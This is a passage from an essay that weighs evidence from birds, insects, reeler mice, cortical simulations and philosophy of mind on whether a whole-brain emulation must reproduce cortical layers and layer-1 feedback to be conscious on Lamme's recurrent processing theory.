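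In the sensory regions, most fibres ran in one of two directions at right angles to each other. Some ran along stacked, layer-like zones, and others crossed the zones, linking them into repeated column-like circuits. The pattern was much the same in regions for touch, vision and hearing. In one of the pigeon's visual pathways, for example, the thalamus sends signals to a zone called the entopallium, which projects to two zones above it, and both project back.

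The returning fibres end in the same zone as the input from the thalamus. Stacho and colleagues point out that mammalian layer 4 receives only modest excitation from other layers, whereas the input zones of birds receive extensive connections back. This looks like a clear exception to the mammalian rule, but the zones belong to the same sensory region, so these connections may be more like those between the layers of V1 than like feedback from V2.

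If birds have visual experience, they are evidence against the layer requirement but not the loop requirement, since their brains have many loops. They are not yet evidence against the two-input requirement, because the tracing shows which zones are connected but not whether a cell receives the returning signals on a separate part of its dendrites.

### Crows that report a faint square

The best-known evidence about experience in birds comes from *A neural correlate of sensory consciousness in a corvid bird* (Nieder, Wagener and Rinnert, 2020). Wagener and Nieder later reanalysed the data and described the task in detail in *Conscious Experience of Stimulus Presence and Absence Is Actively Encoded by Neurons*. Two carrion crows held their heads still in front of a dark screen. In half the trials, a grey square appeared for 300 milliseconds, sometimes so faint that the crows detected it only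 about half the time.

After a delay of 2.5 seconds, a coloured cue showed the crow how to answer. If the cue was red, the crow had to move its head if a square had appeared and stay still if not. If the cue was blue, the rule was reversed. The crow could not know during the delay whether it would have to move, so activity at that time was not simply preparation to move.

The researchers recorded from the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), which has a role in birds similar to that of the mammalian prefrontal cortex. According to Güntürkün (2021), in *The conscious crow*, 262 of the 488 recorded cells were selective for the task. One group responded soon after the square appeared, mostly according to its brightness. Another was active mainly during the delay, and its activity predicted what the crow would report, even when the crow reported a square that had not been there. *Awareness and consciousness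 in humans and animals* puts the early response at about 225 milliseconds and the later one at roughly 380–1000 milliseconds.

The crows' NCL neurons responded first to the stimulus and later in a way that matched the report, which resembles the pattern Lamme found in monkeys. But Lamme's monkey signals came from V1, whereas the NCL is more like the frontal areas he associates with report. On his theory, a crow's visual experience would arise earlier, in visual areas that this experiment did not record from.

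Maldarelli and Güntürkün (2025), in *Conscious birds*, apply Lamme's theory to birds. They find that the anatomy fits, because the visual pathways and the NCL both have connections in each direction. *Input and Output Connections of the Crow Nidopallium Caudolaterale* supports this for the NCL with tracing in crows, which showed that the NCL projects to another region, the arcopallium, and that the arcopallium contains cells that project back. The anatomy doesn't show whether birds need these loops to see. Maldarelli and Güntürkün say that testing this would require controlling the recurrent signals with light.

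They also argue that, because the NCL does not have layers, conscious processing can occur without a cortex-like structure. This does not follow if, as Lamme's theory holds, experience arises in sensory areas, because those are the parts of a bird's brain where Stacho and colleagues found layer-like zones. A crow would then be an example of experience without the mammalian six layers, but not without any layers.

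### Does the crow see the square?

Gutfreund (2024), in *Neuroscience of animal consciousness*, objects that the crow experiment shows that the crows made a decision about a stimulus, not that they experienced it. When a crow gives different answers to the same faint square, something in its brain must differ between the trials. The same is true of any animal that makes choices from unreliable evidence, so finding the difference does not show that the animal felt anything.

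Wagener and Nieder's reanalysis gives this objection some support. They found separate cells that became more active when the crow reported *no* square. Among the cells with enough trials to analyze, 41 were these "no" cells and only 21 were "yes" cells. They interpret the "no" cells as encoding an experience of absence, but the cells could just as well encode the crow's answer, which it had to remember until the cue appeared.

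Other behaviour somewhat broadens the case for bird experience. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe an experiment where pigeons watched flashing lights that could appear to move either horizontally or vertically. The birds' reports switched back and forth although the display did not change, much as people's do. Pigeons evidently organise an ambiguous scene in more than one way, and Lamme emphasises this kind of perceptual organisation in his later account. Gutfreund could still reply that a bird can organise a scene without experiencing it.

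The objection is hard to limit to birds. Gutfreund also applies it to an experiment on monkeys, and thinks that science cannot settle whether any non-human animal has experiences. Someone who agrees can dismiss every counterexample in this section, including the reeler mouse, but must also give up much of the animal evidence for Lamme's theory, because researchers have to infer what monkeys see from the monkeys' behavior. By contrast, Gutfreund reports, the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness holds that there is strong scientific evidence of experience in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects.

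### Insects

Insects have recurrent loops but no cortex, and Lamme leaves open the possibility that they have experiences. Maldarelli and Güntürkün cite evidence that perception of ambiguous stimuli alternates in insects too, which hints that their brains do work comparable to the cortex's. Güntürkün notes that researchers are finding more invertebrates whose wiring could spread a signal widely through the brain, though he has in mind global workspace theory, a rival to Lamme's.

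If insects have experiences, that counts against every form of the layer requirement and against any two-input requirement that specifies pyramidal cells. A looser version, which only requires cells to combine two kinds of input non-additively, could survive if insect neurons do this in some other way. Insects would therefore rule out more than mice or crows would, but it is much less certain that insects experience anything. Someone confident that they don't could cite them as evidence that meeting the loop requirement is not enough for experience.

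### From other animals to a human emulation

Using other animals as counterexamples to the layer requirement risks circular reasoning, particularly with birds. Maldarelli and Güntürkün do not include layers in their list of what Lamme's theory requires. If someone concludes that birds are conscious because they meet the listed requirements, birds cannot also be evidence that omitting layers from the list was correct. The evidence that birds are conscious has to come from another source, such as their behaviour.

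An animal may also do the same job as a human brain by other means, so evidence from birds and insects cannot show that it is safe to simplify human neurons. Suppose that birds keep feedback separate by sending it to different cells, whereas humans send it to a different part of the same cell, the tuft. Both arrangements might let feedback amplify a signal without being mistaken for it. Neither would be necessary for experience in general, but an emulation of a human brain that removed the tufts without adding the extra cells would lose this ability.

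This problem is less serious for the layers themselves, because the reeler mouse loses them while keeping mammalian cells. In one respect, an emulation without layers would change even less. The mutation moves cells, alters axon lengths and weakens thalamic input, whereas a program could drop the layer labels and keep every connection, delay and dendritic compartment.

But a reeler brain develops without layers and has time to compensate, as the stronger excitation between its cortical cells suggests. An emulation would start as a copy of an adult brain that had developed with layers. If its programmers also moved feedback from the tufts to the cell bodies, the good vision of reeler mice would be no evidence that the emulation could still function.

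## Simulations that keep, simplify or omit the layers

In a simulation, a modeller can easily move a feedback synapse from a cell's tuft to its body without changing anything else, which is hardly possible in a living cell. Modellers have built cortical networks at very different levels of detail. Comparing them helps show what happens to layer 1 input as the anatomy is simplified, and which measurements would reveal the change. None of the models below was designed to test Lamme's theory, so they provide only indirect evidence about it.

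### Adding feedback or multiplying by it

Suppose that a model cell receives feedforward input F and feedback B, and has a threshold of 5. The simplest rule adds the inputs:

rate = max(0, F + B − 5).

A gain rule lets feedback multiply the cell's response to feedforward input:

rate = max(0, F − 5) × (1 + 0.25B).

A mixed rule also lets feedback lower the threshold a little:

rate = max(0, F + 0.25B − 5) × (1 + 0.25B).

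| F | B | Adding | Gain | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With a clear stimulus and moderate feedback, the adding cell fires at 9 and the gain cell at 10, a difference that noise in a recording could easily hide. With no stimulus and strong feedback, the adding cell fires at 3 and the gain cell is silent. Tests that use only clear stimuli may therefore not distinguish the two rules.

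Deleting a "layer 1" label from B would not change any rate in the table. The program only needs a list of which synapses contribute to F and which to B, so a programmer could use the scanned anatomy once to sort the synapses and then discard it.

A pure gain rule, however, is too simple for real cortex. It can't account for mouse V1 cells that respond to a pattern surrounding a blank patch, or for feedback that reduces activity by exciting inhibitory cells, as it often does. The mixed rule is closer to the formula that Shai and colleagues fitted to their model cell, in which tuft input raised the maximum rate and lowered the threshold. With no feedforward input, a mixed cell fires only when B exceeds 20, which is a crude form of apical drive.

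### Synapses on branching cells

The most literal way to model feedback is to give each cell its branches and place each synapse on a particular branch. A well-known example is the model of mouse V1 that Yazan Billeh and colleagues published in 2020. In the detailed version, 51,978 compartmental neurons form the centre of a cylinder of tissue, and 178,946 point neurons surround them so that the central cells don't sit at an artificial edge. Input to layer 1 can arrive on the upper branches of a cell whose body is several hundred micrometres below.

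That comes close to the layer requirement, because the model keeps the position of the synapses. However, its dendrites are passive, and only the cell bodies have the channels that produce spikes. Input to the tuft therefore cannot set off the calcium spikes that make synapse position so important in some layer 5 cells.

Rimehaug, Stasik and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering circuit mechanisms of current sinks and sources with biophysical simulations*, adjusted this version to match recordings from mice that saw a bright flash. Most of the 44 mice with usable data, out of 58, showed the same sequence of currents. A sink appeared in layer 4 after about 40 milliseconds, then longer-lasting sinks appeared in layers 5 and 6 from about 50 milliseconds and in layers 1 to 3 from about 60. They compared the model with the recordings by calculating how far the model's sinks and sources would have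 to shift, in depth and time, to match the recorded ones.

Adjusting the strength of synapses altered firing rates with little effect on the currents, and moving synapses along the dendrites altered the currents with little effect on firing rates.

The second result comes from cells with passive dendrites. It may justify ignoring the position of synapses in such cells, but it cannot show what would happen if the tufts could produce spikes, as they did in the slice experiments.

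Without input from higher visual areas, Rimehaug and colleagues' model could match the recorded firing rates but not the currents. With that input, it matched both. The thalamus and the connections within V1 shaped the early sinks and sources, and feedback was crucial for the later ones. An emulation could therefore pass a test of average firing rates in V1 without any feedback from higher areas, and so fail to meet even the loop requirement.

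### Point neurons with a layer label

The Billeh model also has a version made entirely of point neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, each neuron in one version has an exact counterpart in the other, with the same coordinates, inputs and targets. The pair is therefore a nearly ideal test of what dendrites add. Billeh's group found that the two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. But the dendrites in the detailed version could not produce spikes, and the model did not yet include feedback from higher areas, so the result provides little evidence about whether a point neuron can replace a cell with an active tuft.

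Layer 1 causes a problem in such models because a point neuron is located only where its cell body is. *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations*, which uses the point-neuron version, describes its layer 1 as containing a single type of neuron, which is inhibitory, as in real cortex. If a programmer took "feedback ends in layer 1" literally and connected the feedback to the cells in layer 1, all of it would excite inhibitory cells. In the brain, much of it excites the tufts of pyramidal cells whose bodies are in deeper layers, so the model would give that part of the feedback the wrong sign.

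The macaque model of 32 visual areas, which builds on Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann's 2014 model of a single cortical patch, has no layer 1 cells. Its builders used data on the shapes of real cells to estimate which populations have dendrites in each layer, and assigned synapses accordingly. A synapse on a layer 5 cell's tuft in layer 1 thus becomes an ordinary input to that cell, which adds it to its other inputs. This method connects roughly the right cells. An emulation built from a complete scan would have a list of connected cells and would not need to estimate them.

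Models built from point neurons can still produce feedback that modulates cells without driving them. *Top-Down Inputs Enhance Orientation Selectivity in Neurons of the Primary Visual Cortex* presents a spiking model of V1 and V2 in which feedback brings V1 cells balanced excitation and inhibition. The feedback changes their response to a stimulus but does not make them fire, which prevents the two areas from exciting each other into seizure-like activity.

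The net effect in that model is a subtraction from the response to the stimulus. In the notation above, it resembles

rate = max(0, F − kB − 5),

where k is a positive constant. With F = 0 the cell is silent for any B, so the feedback only modulates, yet the cell is still just adding its inputs, with a minus sign in front of one of them. Evidence that feedback modulates is therefore not enough to show that cells combine their inputs in the non-additive way that the two-input requirement describes.

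### One cell with two voltages

A compromise is to keep one apical compartment and merge the rest of the cell into another. Pastorelli, Yegenoglu and colleagues (2025), in *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics*, built such a cell partly to make it cheaper to study dendritic integration theory in large networks. Its two voltages are V_d in the apical (distal) compartment and V_s in the compartment for the cell body. The current that flows from the first to the second is

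g(V_d − V_s),

where g is the conductance between them and stands roughly for the apical trunk.

The model reproduces coincidence firing by adding a fixed amount to V_d shortly after the cell body fires, to imitate the back-propagating spike. If apical input has already raised V_d, this addition triggers a calcium spike and the cell fires a burst. The calcium then opens potassium channels, which end the calcium spike.

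This model represents layer 1 only through the choice to send an input to V_d. That meets the two-input requirement if the programmer sorts the inputs correctly. Pastorelli and colleagues show input from higher areas arriving at the tuft, and sensory and local input arriving near the cell body. The tracing studies show a less clean division, so an emulation should sort synapses by their position on the cell and not by the area they come from.

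The group chose the cell's few tens of parameters with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many sets of values, keeps those that score best and varies them again. The group scored each set on how well it produced three behaviours: amplification when awake, isolation of the tuft in deep sleep, and apical drive in dreams. The model is good evidence that two compartments are enough to produce all three, but it cannot be evidence that real cells behave this way, because the algorithm selected for these behaviours.

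Some earlier networks used carefully tuned point neurons to imitate amplification during learning and sleep. Pastorelli and colleagues object that such networks need precise calibration of the currents that carry context and new evidence, and cannot reproduce the switch to much faster firing. The adding rule above illustrates the first problem, because it gives a rate of 3 both for F = 4 with B = 4 and for F = 8 alone.

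The group also offers an even simpler version, a function made of flat pieces that gives the firing rate directly from the two input currents. It leaves out calcium, the trunk and voltage, but the two inputs still affect the firing rate differently.

### Whole areas joined by feedback

In *A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access*, Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues (2025) model 40 areas of the macaque cortex without layers or individual cells. Each area consists of two excitatory populations and one inhibitory population, and the strengths of the connections between areas come from tracing data.

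The model represents layers only through the SLN index, the share of a pathway that starts above layer 4. It treats that share as feedforward and the rest as feedback. The pathway from the parietal area LIP to V2, for example, has an index of 0.04, so the model treats 96% of it as feedback. The model leaves out which layers feedback ends in, including layer 1.

Feedback can still differ from feedforward input in the cells it contacts and the receptors it acts on. AMPA receptors respond quickly to glutamate, and NMDA receptors more slowly. The group searched for combinations of cells and receptors that would reproduce the brief response in visual areas, followed by sustained activity in frontal and parietal areas, that occurs when a monkey detects a faint stimulus. This required feedforward connections to act mainly on excitatory cells through AMPA receptors, and feedback to reach both excitatory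 and inhibitory cells, with a larger contribution from NMDA receptors.

To simulate a trial, the researchers injected a weak current into V1 for 50 milliseconds. The same current sometimes led to lasting activity in prefrontal cortex, which they counted as a detection, and sometimes did not. They explained this all-or-none result with a simplified model of a single area, whose level of excitation can settle close to 0 or close to 0.5, with a tipping point at about 0.2. The stimulus temporarily removes the low state, so activity starts to climb, at a speed that depends on noise. When the stimulus ends, activity continues to the high state if it has passed the tipping point and falls back to the low state if it has not.

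Although the model has no layers, it also predicted that the share of excitation passing through NMDA receptors should fall from sensory areas to association areas, the opposite of what many researchers had expected. Receptor measurements from 109 regions of the macaque cortex showed this fall, with a correlation of −0.81 between the NMDA share and an area's place in the hierarchy.

Klatzmann and colleagues' paper is less relevant to Lamme's theory than its title suggests. Their model is based on global workspace theory, in which a stimulus becomes conscious when activity spreads suddenly through a wide network. In the model, V1 responds almost identically to detected and missed stimuli, unlike V1 in the monkey recordings that Lamme relies on. They argue that experiments have not consistently found sustained activity in early areas, perhaps because many tasks do not require fine detail. In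 Lamme's terms, they have simulated the fourth stage, which makes report possible. It is unclear whether a model this simple could also reproduce the third stage. Its populations would probably need some way to represent the parts of a scene.

The model meets the first of the three requirements because it has loops between areas. Currents through the different receptors have different time courses, but each population adds them up before responding. The model therefore separates the two kinds of input more by their timing than by how it combines them, so it does not meet the two-input requirement.

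### Training networks with modulating feedback

The comparison closest to the worked example comes from machine learning. Tugsbayar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Top-down feedback in deep neural networks leads to functional differences*, trained networks with four visual areas (V1, V2, V4 and IT, an area at the top of the visual pathway) and three auditory ones. Every area had recurrent connections of its own. Feedback from a higher area multiplied the activity of a lower one by

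m = 1 + max(0, wh + b),

where h is the higher area's activity and w and b are learned. Before the higher area has responded, m is 1. It can never be smaller than 1, so feedback in this form can strengthen activity but cannot weaken or start it.

Each area is a layer in the engineering sense, unrelated to the six layers of the cortex. The model used cortical anatomy only to rank the areas. In human tissue, the layers above layer 4 tend to be thicker and more differentiated in areas nearer the senses, and by this measure the visual areas rank below the auditory ones. In the "brainlike" network, visual areas therefore sent feedforward signals to the auditory areas and received feedback from them. A "reversed" network swapped these roles, and in three others the direction of each connection was chosen at random.

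The networks had to identify pictures paired with sounds. Some pictures were ambiguous and came with a helpful sound, while others were clear and came with a misleading one. The brainlike network was slower to use helpful sounds but quick to ignore misleading ones. When an ambiguous picture came with a mismatched sound, the network followed the picture from the start of training, whereas the others learned to do so later. It still favored vision when the task was to identify sounds. With clear pictures and no sounds, all the networks learned equally well, so the brainlike one was not simply better at vision.

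Feedback that only multiplied hurt performance on some tasks, so the researchers tried "composite" feedback, which also has a weak driving effect, much like the mixed rule above. Most of the networks that had struggled improved greatly. The researchers then built a control network with the same connections, but made every connection between areas driving. It was about as accurate as the brainlike network with composite feedback, so separating the two kinds of input gave no advantage in accuracy.

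The networks differed in how they reached their answers. The driving network's bias toward sight or sound varied with the task and its random starting values, while the brainlike network's bias was stable. In picture tasks with misleading sounds, most of the driving network's auditory areas sorted the sounds into categories, but the brainlike network's mostly did not. Tugsbayar and colleagues conclude that the arrangement of feedback limits the range of solutions a network is likely to find.

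This matters less for an emulation than for a network trained from scratch, because an emulation would start with connections copied from a brain that had already learned and would not need to find the solution itself. But if it used driving connections where the brain has modulating ones, the copied connection strengths might no longer work, and it might learn differently afterwards. It could also judge ambiguous scenes differently from the original person while still doing well on clear ones.

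The networks were small, with about 280,000 parameters, and the stimuli were simple. The sounds were also easier to learn than the pictures, which may explain why the reversed network did not show an equally consistent preference for sound. More importantly for the layer requirement, each area received feedback at only one place. The experiment varied which areas modulated which others and whether feedback multiplied or drove activity, but not the depth at which feedback ended.

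The table summarises what happens to layer 1 in the models of cortex.

| Model | What layer 1 input becomes | Loops with higher areas | Separate, non-additive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billeh, detailed version | Synapses on particular branches | No, though Rimehaug and colleagues added feedback | Very limited, because the dendrites are passive |
| Billeh, point version | Input to the whole cell | No | No |
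| Macaque model of 32 areas | Input to populations with dendrites in layer 1 | Yes | No |
| Pastorelli and colleagues | Input to the apical voltage | Depends on the network | Yes |
| Klatzmann and colleagues | Nothing specific | Yes | Only through receptors of different speeds |

None of these models combines all three features. Researchers could build one that does by giving the detailed Billeh cells active dendrites and connecting them to a similar model of a higher area. They could then move the feedback synapses from the tufts to the cell bodies and adjust their strengths to keep the average effect the same. If the model could still pick out figures from their background, that would be some evidence that the position of feedback does not matter for this task.

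### What disappears with the geometry

Axonal delay is the easiest feature to replace, because a program can store it as a number for each connection. The model by Klatzmann and colleagues has no axonal delays, yet activity reaches its prefrontal areas in a realistic 130–200 milliseconds because the receptors and recurrent loops take time to respond. The researchers searched for settings that gave realistic times, so the result does not show that axonal delays are unimportant in the brain, especially for coincidence firing.

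Electric fields are harder to preserve. Current that enters a tuft and leaves near the cell body creates a voltage difference in the surrounding tissue, and the shape of the field depends on where the synapses are. A point neuron has no separate tuft and cell body, so an emulation made of point neurons could fire exactly as the original brain did and still lack the information needed to calculate the correct EEG. The V1 simulations calculated the voltage outside the cells from the cells' activity, but that voltage did not affect the activity, so leaving it out would not have changed any spikes. In real tissue, fields can slightly affect when neurons fire, so an emulation without them could have slightly different spike timing.

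Merging a tuft into one compartment also loses the difference between its branches. Ten active synapses on one branch may trigger an NMDA spike when ten spread over the whole tuft do not, but a model with a single apical voltage gives the same result in both cases. Pastorelli and colleagues added compartments to their cell that can produce NMDA spikes, which takes more computation. Reproducing this effect requires knowing which synapses are neighbours on a branch, but not how deep the branch lies.

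Much of the cell's chemistry is local too. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) lists processes that a model might include or omit, such as signalling molecules inside cells, signals that travel backwards across synapses, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. A chemical that spreads through tissue reaches cells because they are close, whether or not they are connected. Patches of acetylcholine receptors in mouse layer 1, for instance, could make neighbouring tufts respond alike. A program could give each tuft its own receptor density and chemical concentrations, but it could not calculate how the chemicals spread if it dropped the geometry, because it would need the distances between cells.

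### Choosing the level of detail by testing

Linssen and Koene argue that modellers should decide such questions with functional tests, which compare what the emulation does with what the original brain or person did. They define fidelity as the degree of correspondence between the two. The emulation should match the person's test scores rather than maximise them, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too.

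Some of their proposed tests measure network activity, including how often cells fire, how their spikes correlate and how the network responds to a stimulus. Others measure the person's abilities, such as finding a way through a maze or recalling personal memories. Designers could run progressively less detailed versions of the same emulation and look for the point where the results differ too much from the original. Errors usually grow gradually as modellers merge compartments, and modellers have no established rule for how many compartments are enough.

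The result can depend on the choice of test. In the V1 simulations, the missing feedback was visible in the currents but not in the firing rates. In the trained networks, modulating and driving feedback could be told apart with mismatched pictures and sounds, but not by accuracy. The worked example suggests the same, because the rules differ most when one input is weak or absent. To find out whether an emulation can do without separate apical inputs, designers should therefore test it with stimuli such as a pattern around a blank patch, a Kanizsa figure or a briefly masked picture, and also simulate anaesthesia.

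The Billeh group compared the two versions of its model by firing rates and the stimuli that cells preferred. Linssen and Koene cite this comparison as an example of testing visual acuity, but it did not directly test how well an animal sees. A patch of V1 has no behaviour to test, so nobody yet knows whether the small differences between the versions would affect what a whole simulated mouse could do.

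Numerical settings can produce errors that look like the effects of missing biology. A simulation advances in small time steps, and if they are too long, cells can fire in artificial synchrony. Steps of 5 milliseconds would also blur the narrow time window that coincidence firing depends on. Before concluding that an emulation failed because it lacked dendrites or layers, its designers should check that it still fails with shorter steps.

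Linssen and Koene regard even a comprehensive set of tests as a necessary but not sufficient criterion of fidelity. They also note a lack of agreement on which capacities give an emulation moral status and how to test for them. If a cheaper version with one apical variable per cell and a more expensive version with every branch both passed, a company would have good reason to sell the cheaper one. But buyers who thought that experience depends on the branches themselves would have no reason to change their minds based on the results.

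## Arguments about which details an emulation must copy

If two versions of an emulation pass the same tests, anyone who thinks only one of them has experiences needs a reason beyond the test results. Functionalists hold that a system is conscious because of how its parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. Supporters of biological views hold that living tissue, or the way it computes, also matters. Both views bear on whether an emulation must copy cortical layers, though neither is specifically about them.

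### How finely to describe a brain

A functionalist has to say which parts of a system matter to consciousness. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (qualia are the felt qualities of experience), Chalmers (1995) defines a system's functional organisation by its components, the states each component can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. He argues that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same organisation has exactly the same kind of experience, provided the organisation is described in enough detail to determine how the system is disposed to behave. He calls this the principle of organisational invariance. He thinks a description at the level of neurons is probably detailed enough, and that a coarser one might be too.

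If the components are whole neurons, the description specifies which cells affect which others, and how. If they are parts of neurons, it lists the tuft and the cell body separately. Neither description includes depth. The layers would be included only if a component's position changed its effect on other components.

Some functionalists accept a much coarser description. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that only the brain's inputs and outputs matter. His test case is a computer that replaces the brain and controls the body from an enormous set of spreadsheets. At each moment it looks up the state of the sense organs, sends the listed command to the muscles and opens the next sheet. On Pelczar's view, this machine has a mind just like the original person's. It has no visual areas for feedback to connect, so Lamme's theory gives no reason to think it sees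 anything. Judging emulations by that theory therefore requires a finer description than Pelczar's, though not necessarily one that includes layers.

### Rerouting one cell's input

Chalmers supports his principle with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job, until no neurons are left. If the final system has no experience, then experience either vanished when the surgeons replaced a single neuron or faded along the way. Vanishing at a single neuron would be an abrupt break unlike anything else in nature. If experience faded instead, someone halfway through might watch a basketball game and see only a dull pink while sincerely describing bright red uniforms. This person would reason well but be mistaken about almost everything they were experiencing. Chalmers finds both options so implausible that he concludes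 the final system is conscious.

The same reasoning applies to layer 1. Suppose a surgeon detaches every axon that contacts the tuft of a layer 5 cell in V1 and connects those axons to a small device beside the cell body. The device calculates what the tuft would have done, including any calcium spike, and delivers the resulting current. The cell then fires exactly as it would have before, whatever input it receives. The surgeon repeats the operation on other cells until no feedback ends in layer 1.

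If experience required feedback to end there, the person's experience would have to fade or vanish during these operations, even though every cell kept firing as before and the person kept describing the same scenes. Someone who finds this implausible in Chalmers's case should find it at least as implausible here, because nearly all the brain remains living tissue.

The argument works only if the device preserves the cell's output for every possible input. If the surgeon left out the device and connected the axons directly to the cell body, inputs of 7 and 6 in the earlier example with two thresholds would arrive as a single input of 13, and the cell would fire once instead of producing a burst. The organisation would have changed, so Chalmers's principle would no longer apply. The argument is therefore evidence against the layer requirement but not against the two-input requirement. It doesn't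 support the two-input requirement either, because it doesn't address what happens to experience when the organisation changes.

The Fading Qualia Argument also assumes that rational people are broadly right about their own experiences. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, suggests that theories like Lamme's, which locate experience in local brain activity, give reason to doubt this assumption. On Lamme's theory, people can have experiences that they never report and may even deny having had. A supporter of the theory therefore has less reason than most to find a gap between experience and judgement absurd. Mogensen also cites Ned Block's objection that the person halfway through the replacement could count as malfunctioning, since their ability to introspect has failed.

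Mogensen's own reply is that there may be no definite answer to whether the person halfway through the replacement still has the original vivid experience, though they definitely have no other experience, not even a faded one. This could happen if an experience is a single large pattern of brain activity, because it is vague how many chips a brain can contain and still count as a brain.

Someone who thinks an emulation must copy the layers could adapt this reply by claiming that experience is a pattern of *layered* brain activity. The claim would avoid both of Chalmers's options, but it needs independent support. Every creature we are confident is conscious has neurons, which is at least a reason to include neurons in the definition. If reeler mice are conscious, there is no similar reason to include the layers.

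### What a wiring diagram leaves out

Preserving a cell's output may require much more detail than the thought experiment suggests. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) thinks there is good reason to doubt that a connectome, a diagram of which neurons connect to which, would be enough to reproduce a mind. The worm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, and researchers mapped their connections in 1986, but we still understand little about what the connections do. Chemical modulators act on all its neurons and synapses. In nervous systems generally, such chemicals can make a steadily firing neuron produce bursts, or silence a whole circuit. Drugs can make people sleepy, excited or prone to hallucinations, probably without changing any connections.

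Mandelbaum thinks the best functionalist response is that the functions that matter lie below the level of the neuron, perhaps far below it. That would save functionalism but make emulation much less practical. Much of emulation's appeal is that engineers could copy a brain without understanding it, but a copy accurate to the molecule would require vastly more data than a wiring diagram.

Layered feedback provides another example for his argument. Two brains could have identical lists of connected cells even if feedback reached the tufts in one and the cell bodies in the other. Even a complete list of connected cells would therefore not meet the two-input requirement.

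But an emulation could include more than a wiring diagram without copying every molecule. Drugs affect the mind at least partly by changing what neurons do, and a program can represent many such changes without simulating the underlying chemistry, as with the coupling strength k discussed earlier. Mandelbaum's examples show that an emulation needs some information of this kind, but not how much, and they give no particular reason to think that it needs the layers.

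Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, makes a more demanding argument about multiple realizability, the idea that the same mental state can occur in systems made from very different materials. Cao doubts that this is true of brains in practice, because their chemical signalling and metabolism are so closely intertwined that few other materials could do everything neurons do. Pelczar contrasts this view with that of Block, who thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness besides its functions, whereas Cao thinks that biology matters because of functions that nothing else can perform. Cao's argument is therefore compatible with Chalmers's principle, but she doubts that a chip could meet the principle's condition.

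Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise Cao's requirements for a replacement neuron. It would have to respond to many different chemicals, in a way that varied across its surface and depended on its history, and keep modifying itself. Spikes are only part of a neuron's output. Cao notes that a dendrite can produce local spikes that rarely affect the cell body but cause the dendrite to release transmitter nearby. Some signals, such as the gas nitric oxide, also spread through tissue without synapses.

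The surgeon's device preserves the spikes in the rerouted cell's axon, but not any effects its tuft had on neighbouring cells in layer 1. To preserve the cell's whole output, the device would also have to release the same substances in the same places. A functionalist could therefore have a reason to care where feedback arrives, even if moving it didn't change that cell's firing.

Cao herself quotes a good reply from Mazviita Chirimuuta, who argues that living systems keep working in much the same way while their parts constantly change, as a tornado keeps its shape while air moves through it. If so, many of the finest details make no lasting difference, and the important patterns may only be visible at an intermediate scale. Cao is less confident that such patterns exist for the brain as a whole. But even if local chemical signals matter, they are a reason for an emulation to copy the distances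 between cells, not the six layers. The tufts in a reeler mouse's brain also have very different neighbours, and the mouse can still see.

### Objections from biology

The biological objections to conscious machines apply to some emulations more than others. Aru and colleagues argue against conscious language models partly because these models contain nothing like a pyramidal cell with two compartments, and artificial networks usually lack the metabotropic receptors that help couple the compartments. A detailed emulation could include both, so this part of their argument is a stronger case for the two-input requirement than against emulation.

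Another part of the argument would apply even to a very detailed emulation. Programs that model neural circuits leave out most of the processes inside each neuron. Aru and colleagues consider this reasonable if consciousness depends on interactions between neurons, but they stress that nobody knows whether it does. They compare consciousness to cellular respiration, the process by which cells obtain energy. Respiration needs real molecules, and a program that represents it does not keep anything alive. If consciousness is similar, programmers may have removed it when they simplified the cells. Aru and colleagues present this only as a possibility and do not claim that software can never be conscious.

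However, the comparison with respiration assumes too much. A simulated cell produces no energy, but a simulated calculator does add, and the two sides disagree about whether experience is more like energy or more like addition. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes the related point that a physical difference between a simulation and a living process does not show that biology is necessary, because the two may still perform a similar function. Campero and colleagues, who include Aru, classify this kind of objection as a serious practical challenge to digital consciousness, not as an argument that it is impossible.

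In 2025, Borjan Milinkovic and Aru proposed a view they call biological computationalism. Milinkovic (2026), in *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, argues that brains compute, but not as ordinary computers do. They mix discrete events, such as spikes, with continuous changes in voltage and chemistry, and tight energy limits shape how they work. Most importantly for emulation, their computation is "scale-inseparable", meaning that the algorithm can't be cleanly separated from the hardware that runs it. In a layer 5 cell, for example, membrane channels affect whether tuft input causes a burst, bursts affect the surrounding circuit, and the brain's overall arousal affects the channels.

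Milinkovic thinks that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, it may require a machine whose physical processes are organised in a similar way. A better program on an ordinary computer might not be enough. He is not arguing that only carbon-based life can be conscious.

This does not support requiring software to reproduce the layers. If an ordinary computer is the wrong kind of machine, an emulation that assigns every synapse to the correct layer fails for the same reason as one that ignores the layers. In a purpose-built machine, a component's physical position might matter more, for instance if electric fields in one part affected signals in another.

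A functionalist can reply that the entanglement of scales is a reason to describe the brain in more detail, not to think that no description is detailed enough. If a model of firing rates leaves out something that ion channels do, a programmer can add the channels. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) also says that many critics confuse two claims: that a computation exists only relative to how an observer labels a machine's states, and that it depends on how the machine is physically implemented. A functionalist can reject the first claim and still hold that consciousness depends on an organisation the machine physically has.

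On that view, a "layer 1" tag that affects nothing else in the program cannot make the program conscious. The reply is less helpful on whether an ordinary processor, which may update the simulated cells in batches, physically has a brain's organisation. The answer to that question would be the same with or without the layers.

### The three requirements as arguments

Each requirement can now be set out as premises and a conclusion, with the premise that carries the most weight in italics. The case for the loop requirement runs as follows:

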